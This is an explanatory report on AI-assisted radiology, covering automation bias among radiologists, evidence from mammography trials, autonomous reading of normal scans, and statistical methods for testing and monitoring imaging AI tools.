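Radiologists can give AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

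| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. That group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The study doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Part of the gap could come from correct suggestions improving the ratings in the third column.

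*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the software marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% unaided. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 such ratings, but the pattern matches the mammography result.

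In cancer screening, a lesion the software fails to mark is more dangerous than a false mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. For the 14 cancers the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47. This change is small, but it fits the idea that readers search less thoroughly when the software marks nothing.

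False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because the marks came with scores, and readers took a low score as a reason not to worry. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which the marks scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that mammogram without AI, but only two did with AI.

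An earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues shows how the same change in attention can help. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that they spent more time looking at the lesions with AI, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that they looked at less of the breast. Looking mainly where the software points is efficient when it points to the cancer, but a radiologist who does this may miss a cancer elsewhere.

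Drafted reports could make mistakes harder to notice, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this plausible, but the studies it covers did not test it. At Northwestern, reviewers found no drop in accuracy when radiologists worked from drafts. But the researchers did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so the study could not measure how many a radiologist would catch.

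### Why trials still found more cancers

Radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM found more cancers with AI, despite the damage that wrong advice does. The main reason is probably that the experiments contained many more AI mistakes than ordinary screening does. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set used by Taib and colleagues, and 13 of 115 in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues.

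If radiologists' sensitivity for the 13 cancers the software missed fell by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British experiment, they would miss about four more cancers. To make up for this, they would need to find four more of the 102 cancers the software flagged, an improvement of four percentage points. AI can therefore raise the overall detection rate while making radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses, and a trial that reports only overall detection will not show this decline.

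Test sets also contain far more cancer than ordinary screening. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second case probably searches hard without help. In real screening, an AI mark may matter more because it interrupts a long run of normal mammograms. Radiologists may also accept reassurance from AI more readily when cancer is rare. In an editorial on the Gommers study that Diagnostic Imaging covered, Jeremy Wolfe called for tests in a screening population with a realistic amount of cancer.

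The trials also tested more than advice. In MASAI, the software decided who got a second reader, and the radiologists used it for months rather than for a few sessions. The gains are less consistent in studies of advice alone. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI assistance.

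### Reading first and hiding the score

To keep their judgement independent, Pesapane recommends that radiologists form an opinion before opening the AI's output, which he calls the cheapest protection available. An experiment he led, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, gives this limited support. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and in 33.9% when they had already read the mammogram.

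The two figures aren't quite comparable. Some of the radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it, whereas those who read the image first abandoned a correct answer. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also found no evidence that the order of reading affected accuracy. Recording a first opinion is still useful because it lets a hospital count how often AI advice leads a radiologist to change a right answer to a wrong one.

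Hiding the score should protect readers better if the software can only add suspicion. In the Aberdeen study, readers saw the software's opinion only if it favoured a recall they had decided against, so they never saw a low score that might have reassured them. The drawback is that software used this way can't prevent false alarms. The study did not compare this approach with showing the score from the start.

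A hospital that shows marks could lower the threshold so the software leaves fewer cancers unmarked. Taib and colleagues favour this because their readers could dismiss false marks. But they also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold produces more marks unless the software improves, so a hospital may have to accept either longer reading times or more missed cancers.

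### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Software can also show radiologists a heatmap of the areas that influenced its result. In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often with heatmaps, at a rate of 17.8% when they saw the advice before reading the image and 17.2% when they read the image first. But they always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed. The planted mistakes may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the heatmap would sometimes have contradicted the recommendation if the researchers changed only the recommendation. When real software makes a mistake, its heatmap may make the mistake more convincing.

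In another, less encouraging experiment, clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and should prompt a second look instead of reassuring the radiologist.

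Conveying an AI's uncertainty to radiologists takes more than displaying a probability. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities, and they did worse when the AI was uncertain. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer system that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group, for which radiologists should disregard the AI and use their own judgement. In a study presented in December 2026, sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, and specificity did not differ significantly.

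These are large gains, but the test set must have had a high proportion of cancers, because the negative predictive value without AI was only 66.4%, compared with 99.9% in ordinary American screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger studies and tests in varied screening populations were needed.

### Test cases, pace and feedback

Radiologists get little practice at catching the software's mistakes. At the American cancer rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year sees about 30 women with cancer. Software as accurate as the German tool would miss three or four of these cancers. That is too few for radiologists to notice if they have become worse at finding the cancers the software misses, and they may never hear about the ones they miss themselves.

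A hospital could insert past mammograms with known cancers, including some that the software missed, into the ordinary worklist. Reading forty such cases a year would take each radiologist less than an hour. The cases would test how well the radiologist and the software work together under normal conditions. None of the experiments described here tried this in routine work, so the benefit is unproven. Radiologists who know about the test cases might search harder than usual, which could improve their reading but inflate the results.

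Time is a poor measure of attention, which weakens the case for limiting the pace of reading, even though German radiologists typically spent just 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took slightly longer with AI and were no more accurate. Timing the British readers would not reveal the change in their eye movements. A minimum reading time would also use up some of the time that the hospital hoped to save.

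Telling radiologists how often they were right when they overruled the AI might help more than further training on the AI's accuracy. The fact-checkers underused AI mainly because they overrated their own judgement, and Martin's result suggests that radiologists with realistic self-assessments gain more from AI. Neither study tested this kind of feedback.

Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note whenever the radiologist and the AI disagree. After a year, the notes would show where the tool tends to fail in that department. They would not include cancers that both missed, which are discovered only when someone diagnoses them later.

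### Losing the skill to check

Every remedy depends on the radiologist being able to read the image well without help. Specialists might lose that ability if they rely on AI for years, and trainees might never develop it. A trainee who always sees the software's marks gets less practice at searching an unmarked image, which is the skill radiologists need when the software misses something.

The radiology evidence is mostly about how doctors read images while they can see the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the output showed them something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason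 was trust in the AI. A resident may learn from looking again at an overlooked finding, but probably not from simply feeling more certain. The study did not test how well the residents read mammograms afterwards without AI.

The MASAI trial offers slight evidence on whether specialists' skills fade when they use AI, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms with and without it throughout the trial. Without AI, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women up to the safety check and about 4.6 per 1,000 among the women who joined later. Fading skill could explain this fall, and it would also make AI look better by comparison. But the difference is only six or seven cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

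Evidence from other fields supports part of the concern. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and the online fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident. Both findings suggest that people do less of the work when a machine seems reliable. Neither shows that radiologists lose skill, or how quickly. Radiologists read thousands of images a year and may get enough practice to stay competent even with AI.

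Hospitals could check whether radiologists' unaided reading changes by having them read a set of mammograms without AI before adopting a tool and again each year, using new cases of similar difficulty. For trainees, a fair test would compare the unaided reading of those who learned with AI and those who learned without it. Until such results exist, reserving some unaided reading for trainees is a reasonable precaution, though it would give up some of the time that AI might save.

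## Deciding whether some scans need no radiologist

If radiologists hurry through mammograms tagged "normal" and catch few of the software's mistakes, a hospital may ask whether having them read those scans is worthwhile. Health services have gone furthest toward relying on software alone in tuberculosis screening, often where radiologists were already scarce.

### Tuberculosis screening

Screening programmes use chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis because many infectious people don't feel ill. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* cites surveys in which 40–79% of people with infectious tuberculosis did not report the classic symptoms, such as a long-lasting cough. The World Health Organization (2021) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret these X-rays for people aged 15 and over.

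WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The evidence came from three evaluations in different populations, and WHO gave their results as ranges because it could not combine them. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in newer guidelines. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that six products met WHO's standards by then, up from three in 2021. WHO sets no universal threshold and expects programmes to calibrate the software locally.

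In tuberculosis screening, the software's score determines who needs another test, and a laboratory test then confirms or rules out the disease. In Uganda, staff screened people with portable X-ray machines and asked for a sputum sample from everyone who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary laboratory test. Programmes rarely test people with low scores, so those who have tuberculosis usually go home undiagnosed. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* points out that the software's true accuracy is hard to estimate without those tests. The same problem arises in any arrangement where nobody checks the images the software clears.

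### Normal chest X-rays

The Lithuanian company Oxipit took a narrower approach with ChestLink, which received a European certificate in 2022. ChestLink looks for abnormalities on adult chest X-rays and signs off the ones it confidently rates as normal, and radiologists read the rest. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many it could clear with high certainty.

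Oxipit puts the potential saving at 15% to 40% of daily reporting. A Danish test covered by AuntMinnie found a smaller saving. Among 1,529 patients, radiologists classified 429 X-rays as normal and ChestLink cleared 120 of them, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. The saving depends on how many X-rays are normal. In a British archive described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, 45% of 82,761 reports were normal, compared with 28% in the Danish test. If ChestLink cleared the same share of normal X-rays in the archive as it did in Denmark, radiologists would have about an eighth fewer X-rays to report.

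Khashayar Rafat Zand, who has practised radiology in Canada, argues for ChestLink in McGill Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*. He cites a sensitivity of up to 99.8% for critical findings, against 72–93% for radiologists. This comparison makes ChestLink look better than it is, because passing an abnormal X-ray to a radiologist counts as a correct result, so software that cleared nothing would have a sensitivity of 100%. In Denmark, ChestLink passed roughly nine in ten of the X-rays to radiologists.

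### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software is certified to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read every other screening mammogram. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it does not apply to a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump. It places the software in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Regulators acted earlier in other specialties. In 2018, American regulators authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina.

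Vara attributes the certificate partly to a monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON first sets an operating point for each site, which determines which mammograms the software may clear. Once the site is running, ATMON compares every prediction with the site's performance. It tracks changes in mammography machines, technical faults, daily performance figures, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these figures move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading.

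Vara operates ATMON itself. According to Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*, the company also adjusts the thresholds and informs hospitals of its findings and decisions in review sessions. In its announcements, Vara doesn't specify the limits, how long a problem might take to cross them, or whether radiologists would recheck the mammograms that the software had cleared before the alarm. Those mammograms matter most because the women already have a normal result.

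Some failures should show up within days. If a new mammography machine lowered all the software's scores, the share of mammograms cleared would jump. Missed cancers take much longer to notice. Suppose a site screens 25,000 women a year and finds 150 cancers. If the software began wrongly clearing a tenth of those cases, the site would find 135 cancers, but chance alone often moves the yearly count by 12 or more.

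Vara cites PRAIM, a study it funded, as important evidence. But radiologists read every mammogram in that study, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* emphasised. The article added that Vara had not named the body that assessed the software.

If the software's "normal" tags had been final in PRAIM, about one woman in 13,000 in the AI group would have had a cancer missed that radiologists in fact found. That rate is low, but it leaves out tumours that the radiologists also missed after seeing the tag. Vara may also use a different threshold when nobody reads the cleared mammograms.

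Simulations had suggested for years that software could clear many mammograms, though the software did not decide any patient's care. Ridley reports in *Radiologists and AI* that Vara's software could have cleared 63% of examinations in a study of nearly 1.2 million German mammograms. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish analysis of 547 patients and 6,817 healthy women, in which software could have halved radiologists' reading without clearing any cancer they would have found.

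### Where nobody reads the image today

| Use | What the software decides alone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis screening | Who needs a laboratory test | Recommended by WHO; used in countries such as Uganda |
| ChestLink | Which chest X-rays are normal | Certified in Europe; installed at a Lithuanian clinic |
| Vara | Which screening mammograms are clearly normal | Certified in Europe; subject to national guidelines |

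The Lithuanian clinic, in Kaunas, takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year. It uses ChestLink for health checks of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Most people at such checks are presumably healthy, which suits the software. AuntMinnieEurope also reported that a hospital in Cyprus chose a version that drafts reports for radiologists. In *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, Sectra, the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, recommends full autonomy for sites that already use the semi-autonomous version.

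Vara's certificate lets the company sell its software for this use but does not require any screening programme to adopt it. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, wrote in the announcement that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". More than half of Germany's screening programme runs on Vara's software, but a binding national guideline governs reading there, and Eisemann and colleagues describe two radiologists reading each mammogram. Germany would presumably have to change its rules before its programme could use the software this way.

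Hall (2026) reported in *The Reading Room Podcast* that the Korean company Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm. This differs from Vara's new certificate because a human still does the first reading. In the United States, a radiologist always makes the final interpretation of a mammogram, according to the patient information site DenseBreast-info.

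### The New York proposal

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the country, wants to change the American practice. At a forum on 25 March 2026, he suggested that AI read images first and that radiologists check only those it finds abnormal. He said hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if they took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. He expected major savings and better access to breast screening.

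Katz asked the other hospital heads whether there was any reason not to push for a change in New York's rules. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said the AI used there was "actually better than human beings". He added that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong "only about 3 times out of 10,000".

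Katz's proposal goes well beyond Vara's certificate, which lets software clear only the mammograms it rates as clearly normal. It would also leave doubtful cases unread unless the software rated them abnormal. It extends to X-rays of ill patients, for which the software would have to rule out dozens of possible findings before rating a scan normal.

Radiologists objected within days. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and deaths. He did not estimate how many patients it would harm or kill, or how many are harmed by radiologists' own mistakes. The Doctors Council (2026), a union representing doctors in Katz's hospitals, said that new technology should strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it.

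Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, challenged the claimed savings. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he put radiology labour at less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, or under $92 million a year. The department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, and replacing every radiologist would not close that gap. It could still free money that a poor hospital needs, so Brunner's reply weakens the claim that the savings would rescue a hospital's finances more than it weakens the proposal itself.

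Rishi Seth, a radiologist at the software company Rad AI, argued in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that a hospital, a doctor and a vendor could dispute who should be held responsible for a missed diagnosis, leaving patients to bear the risk. He also noted that most tools are designed to detect a single finding, which limits what they could replace.

### "About 3 times out of 10,000"

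Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds, because a hospital that cleared 10,000 women without looking at their mammograms would be wrong only 61 times, based on the American screening figures given earlier. At Lubarsky's rate, the software's normal results would be wrong about one-twentieth as often.

How many cancers this means depends on how many women are cleared. The table shows the numbers for the same 10,000 women if the claim is true.

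| Share cleared | Women cleared | Cancers missed | Share of all 61 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 2.1 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 2.7 | 4.4% |

Katz's plan comes closest to the bottom row, because radiologists would read only the mammograms the software flags as abnormal. The software would have to flag about 58 of the 61 cancers while clearing nine in ten women. Radiologists flagged 53 of the 61 at a similar recall rate, and about 9 in 10,000 of their normal results were wrong. The National Cancer Institute estimates that routine mammography misses about 20% of breast cancers (Fortune, 2024), which would be 12 of the 61.

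Published results for other software are less impressive when it clears so many women. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, Transpara scored 14,133 examinations below 10, and 13 of those women had cancer, which is also about 9 in 10,000. Clearing fewer women doesn't guarantee a better figure. On American mammograms, clearing 36% with the Mirai model would have missed about 7 cancers per 10,000 women cleared, in addition to those the radiologists had already missed.

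Lubarsky's number almost exactly matches a Norwegian result. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated clearing mammograms with lower AI scores among 99,489 women. Of the 55,150 women with scores of 1 to 5, 15 had a screen-detected cancer, or 2.7 in 10,000. Of the 70,447 with scores up to 7, 21 did, or 3.0 in 10,000. These counts leave out interval cancers.

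Leaving out interval cancers can change the answer severalfold. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, clearing the lowest-scoring 70% with Vara's software would have missed about 1.5 screen-detected cancers per 10,000 women cleared. These are the additional cancers the programme would miss if it removed its radiologists. Adding interval cancers raises the figure to about 10 per 10,000, which is how often a normal result would be wrong, the rate Lubarsky was describing.

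Interval-cancer rates for whole programmes are also well above 3 in 10,000. The rate is 8 in 10,000 over one year in the United States, and about 16 to 18 over two years in the Dutch programme and MASAI. A figure of 3 would be ordinary if it excluded interval cancers and remarkable but possible if it included them, since software that clears only the easiest mammograms should do better than a whole programme.

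Lubarsky may also have been describing radiologists who use AI, since American radiologists still make the final decision. To judge his claim, a hospital would have to know:

- whether the negative results came from the software alone
- what share of women received one
- whether the count includes interval cancers, and how long anyone followed the women
- how many women and how many cancers the figure is based on
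- how common cancer was among them, given that he excluded women at high risk
- how many of the missed cancers a radiologist would have found
- which product, version and mammography machines were involved

### How many cases rule out a given miss rate

A hospital could test such a claim by following the patients whom the software clears. If it follows *n* patients and the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no missed cancer is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so finding no missed cancer among *n* patients rules out miss rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

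| Miss rate to rule out | Cleared cases needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Even good software, with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, would have a 63% chance of failing this test by missing at least one cancer among 10,000 women. To rule out a miss rate of 3 in 10,000, the hospital would then need about 16,000 cases in total if the software had missed one cancer, or about 26,000 if it had missed three. Even the Norwegian simulation, with 15 missed cancers among 55,150 cleared examinations, is compatible with a true miss rate of about 4 in 10,000.

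Small tests of chest X-ray software provide very little evidence about rare mistakes. In Denmark, ChestLink cleared 120 normal X-rays. Even if software cleared that many without a mistake, its true miss rate could still be one in 40.

The follow-up also takes time. A service that screens 20,000 women a year, and whose software clears half of them, would need a year to collect 10,000 cleared cases and at least another year for missed cancers to appear. Having a radiologist reread the mammograms would be faster, but would not reveal tumours that both the radiologist and the software miss. If the company updates the software in the meantime, the count of missed cancers may no longer apply.

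### Arguments for and against

Autonomous reading is easiest to justify where no radiologist is available. Min, Halton and colleagues (2025), who work for Médecins Sans Frontières, note in *Scanned* that tuberculosis software gives an immediate result in places with few expert readers. There, a tool that misses some patients may still find many whom nobody would have examined. New York has radiologists, so a tool used there has to be compared with them. Katz would reply that the savings could pay for screening more women.

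At the Swedish pace of 29 women an hour, clearing 5,000 mammograms without a radiologist would save a single-reading service only about 170 hours, or roughly a tenth of one radiologist's working year. To estimate the money saved, Rafat Zand imagines a Canadian programme that pays $10 for each of 25,000 visa X-rays. In the first year, the programme would pay a radiologist $8 to glance at each normal X-ray and the vendor $1. He puts the saving at $49,500, but those fees save only $1 per normal X-ray, so the total could not exceed $25,000.

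Removing routine work could also shorten the wait for results. The Kaunas clinic can send healthy people home soon after their X-ray. Patients with suspicious images might also benefit if radiologists read those images sooner. However, faster reports did not lead to earlier lung cancer diagnoses in LungIMPACT.

Readers in the British eye-tracking experiment became worse at spotting the cancers that AI missed when they used it. This is an argument against showing radiologists the software's reassurance first, since they might find considerably more if they read the same mammogram without seeing a "normal" tag. It is also a less obvious argument for dropping human review, because paying radiologists to read every cleared mammogram may add little if they accept the software's reassurance anyway. But a hospital that can afford good readings should compare those with no reading, rather than judge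 human review by the results of hurried ones.

Rare findings are the main clinical worry. A type of tumour that appears once in 50,000 examinations has an 18% chance of turning up in a test of 10,000, and the software may have been trained on few examples. In Norway, 12 suspicious-looking cancers received low scores. This weakens the argument supporters can make that strange images should go to a radiologist because autonomous tools clear only images they confidently rate as normal.

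Faulty software can also affect far more women than a radiologist whose eyesight is failing. Vara reports more than 250,000 screenings a month. If its software cleared half of them everywhere and a faulty update added 3 missed cancers per 10,000 cleared women, about 37 more cancers would be missed every month. But a company can examine an error shared by all its sites and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 100 radiologists who make different mistakes.

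In *The Reading Room Podcast*, the American breast specialist Amy Patel questioned whether the evidence and rules were strong enough to justify removing the human reader, and said that drift still worried her despite continuous monitoring. Monitoring is difficult because nobody looks at the cleared images. Radiologists could read a random tenth of them, which would catch a large failure but miss a small one. If 10,000 cleared mammograms included 3 detectable cancers, the sample would contain 0.3 of them on average.

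An autonomous service would also need a safe default for ordinary computer faults. De Vries and colleagues reported that in Aberdeen an old coding error ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the software never received the images of 4,992 women. It rejected another 10.4% of examinations because they fell outside its limits. Nobody came to harm, because people read every mammogram. An autonomous service would have to leave each examination on the radiologists' worklist until the software had cleared it.

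Both sides compare the software to an autopilot. Muff says that ATMON signals when radiologists should take back control, much as pilots take over for landing. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School says he would still choose a plane with two pilots. Succi's comparison fits the present arrangement better than Muff's fits autonomous reading, because pilots are aboard every flight and can respond before it ends, whereas ATMON may alert a radiologist only after many women have received their results.

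### The trial that would decide

The evidence lacks a randomised trial in which AI alone reads some mammograms. The MASAI, EDITH and PRISM trials all keep at least one human reader for every mammogram.

In the decisive trial, software would score all the mammograms, and women with scores below the threshold would be randomly divided into two groups. One group would receive a normal result from the software alone. Radiologists would read the other group's mammograms as usual, without seeing the scores. Randomising only these women would avoid diluting the comparison with mammograms that radiologists would read in either case. The researchers would count interval cancers and follow both groups through the next screening, where other missed tumours would appear, probably larger or more advanced.

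The trial would have to be very large. In the Norwegian data, about 9 in 10,000 low-scoring women had an interval cancer. A trial would need more than 150,000 low-scoring women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 3 per 10,000, assuming the true rate is the same in both groups. If the software cleared 70% of examinations, that would mean screening about 440,000 women, fewer than EDITH plans to include. But if leaving the mammograms unread caused even 1.5 more interval cancers per 10,000, the trial would need about four times as many women to show that the increase was below 3 per 10,000.

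## Testing a tool locally, monitoring it and switching it off

A trial tests one version of a tool on particular machines, so a hospital that buys the tool has to check whether it works on the hospital's own machines, and later whether it still does. The American College of Radiology (2026), or ACR, announced that its council had approved a guideline for this work, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The text put to the council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers the process from the first request for a tool to its withdrawal. Hospitals may depart from its advice.

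### Before the tool reaches patients

A hospital starts by setting up a governance group, which approves tools, tests and monitors them, and withdraws them if necessary. The group needs at least one physician who interprets images, alongside people such as physicists, IT staff and lawyers, though one person can fill several roles. The company that makes a tool takes no part in decisions about it, and neither does the radiologist who asked for it. The minutes should record what would make the group withdraw the tool. These criteria are easier to agree on before the department depends on the tool.

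The group then keeps an inventory of every tool, including its version, intended patients and rules for which scans it receives. British law requires part of this inventory. Since October 2024, providers have had to list any software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. It makes sense to list the X-ray machines too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that the Hologic machines tested by one British physics department ran between two and six software versions at the same time. Each image file records the version, so a computer can check for changes every day.

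The next step is a local acceptance test. In a letter to the US Food and Drug Administration, the American College of Radiology (2025) described how some institutions test a tool over three to six months. They run it on past cases with known outcomes, then let a few radiologists use it on current patients, and only then release it to everyone. The group should set the pass mark before the test, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

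The more past cancers the test includes, the better it distinguishes good tools from weak ones. Suppose the group accepts any tool that flags at least 85 of 100 past cancers. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass 96% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 80% would pass about one time in eight. If the hospital has only 20 past cancers and requires the tool to flag at least 17, the weaker tool would pass four times in ten. An American clinic that reads 4,000 mammograms a year finds about 21 cancers in them, so it would need almost five years of images to reach 100. Some of the cases should be interval cancers, so that the test can show whether the tool catches cancers that radiologists miss.

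Even a small test can reveal a badly set threshold. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia (the software later used in the GEMINI study) would have recalled 48% of women screened in Aberdeen between 2016 and 2019, whereas the radiologists and other readers there recalled 5%.

Before the launch, staff learn which patients the tool is for and where it tends to fail. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that they practise overriding wrong outputs in a simulation. The American text calls for further training after every new version, and for hospitals to log in a standard form whether radiologists accept, reject or override each output. Without that log, a hospital whose results change will struggle to tell whether the software or the radiologists changed.

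### Why counting cancers is too slow

The obvious way to monitor a screening tool is to count the cancers found. Suppose detection falls from 6 to 5 per 1,000 women, so that the service misses one in six of the cancers it used to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of examinations needed both before and after the change is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

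where *p*₁ is 0.006, *p*₂ is 0.005, and 7.85 follows from the two chosen risks. The answer is about 86,000 examinations in each period.

A service that screens 20,000 women a year would need more than four years to collect enough examinations before the change, and more than four years after it. By then, it would have missed cancers in about 86 women that it would previously have found. Even if the service already knew its old rate precisely, it would need about 44,000 examinations after the change. Counting interval cancers would take even longer.

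Some other measures respond much sooner. The table uses the same formula for a service that screens 400 women a week.

| Change | Examinations needed in each period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags 30% of women instead of 10% | 60 | 1 day |
| Software flags 13% instead of 10% | 1,800 | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Cancers found fall from 6 to 5 per 1,000 | 86,000 | More than 4 years |

A hospital can set limits for such a measure in advance using statistical process control, which the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes as a technique borrowed from manufacturing. If the software normally flags 10% of 400 women a week, the count should stay between 22 and 58, and chance alone would push it outside those limits only about once in seven years. Narrower limits of 28 to 52 would catch smaller changes but raise a false alarm every few months. Counts in real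 services vary more, because the mix of women also changes. Kelly and colleagues saw such large weekly swings in London that they warned drift would be hard to detect.

### What the faster signals miss

The flag rate mostly depends on how often the software flags healthy women. It can stay at 10% while the software misses more cancers, if the software also flags more healthy women. The final recall rate is a weaker sign of a software fault, because radiologists dismiss most of the extra flags before patients are recalled.

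The distribution of scores has the same weakness. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, compared the scores of 36,581 examinations at four American centres with a reference distribution. They work for Therapixel, the French company behind the tool. The correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, and they concluded that the software was behaving as expected. If it was, there was no fault to detect, so the study can't show whether a real one would have set off an alert. It also can't show that the software was accurate. Screening finds cancer in six women in 1,000. If a tool gave half of them a low score instead of a 10, the share of women scoring 10 would fall only from 10% to 9.7%.

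An update to Transpara changed which cancers received the top score of 10, although the share of examinations with that score barely moved. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, reports that 10.1% of examinations scored 10 with the old version and 10.7% with the new one. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 dropped below it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. The update was an improvement overall, but under MASAI's rule, which gives examinations scoring below 10 only one reader, those 11 women would have lost their second reader. The largest change in the distribution was a rise in the share of examinations scoring 2, from 5.0% to 9.1%, which was harmless under that rule because scores below 10 are all treated the same.

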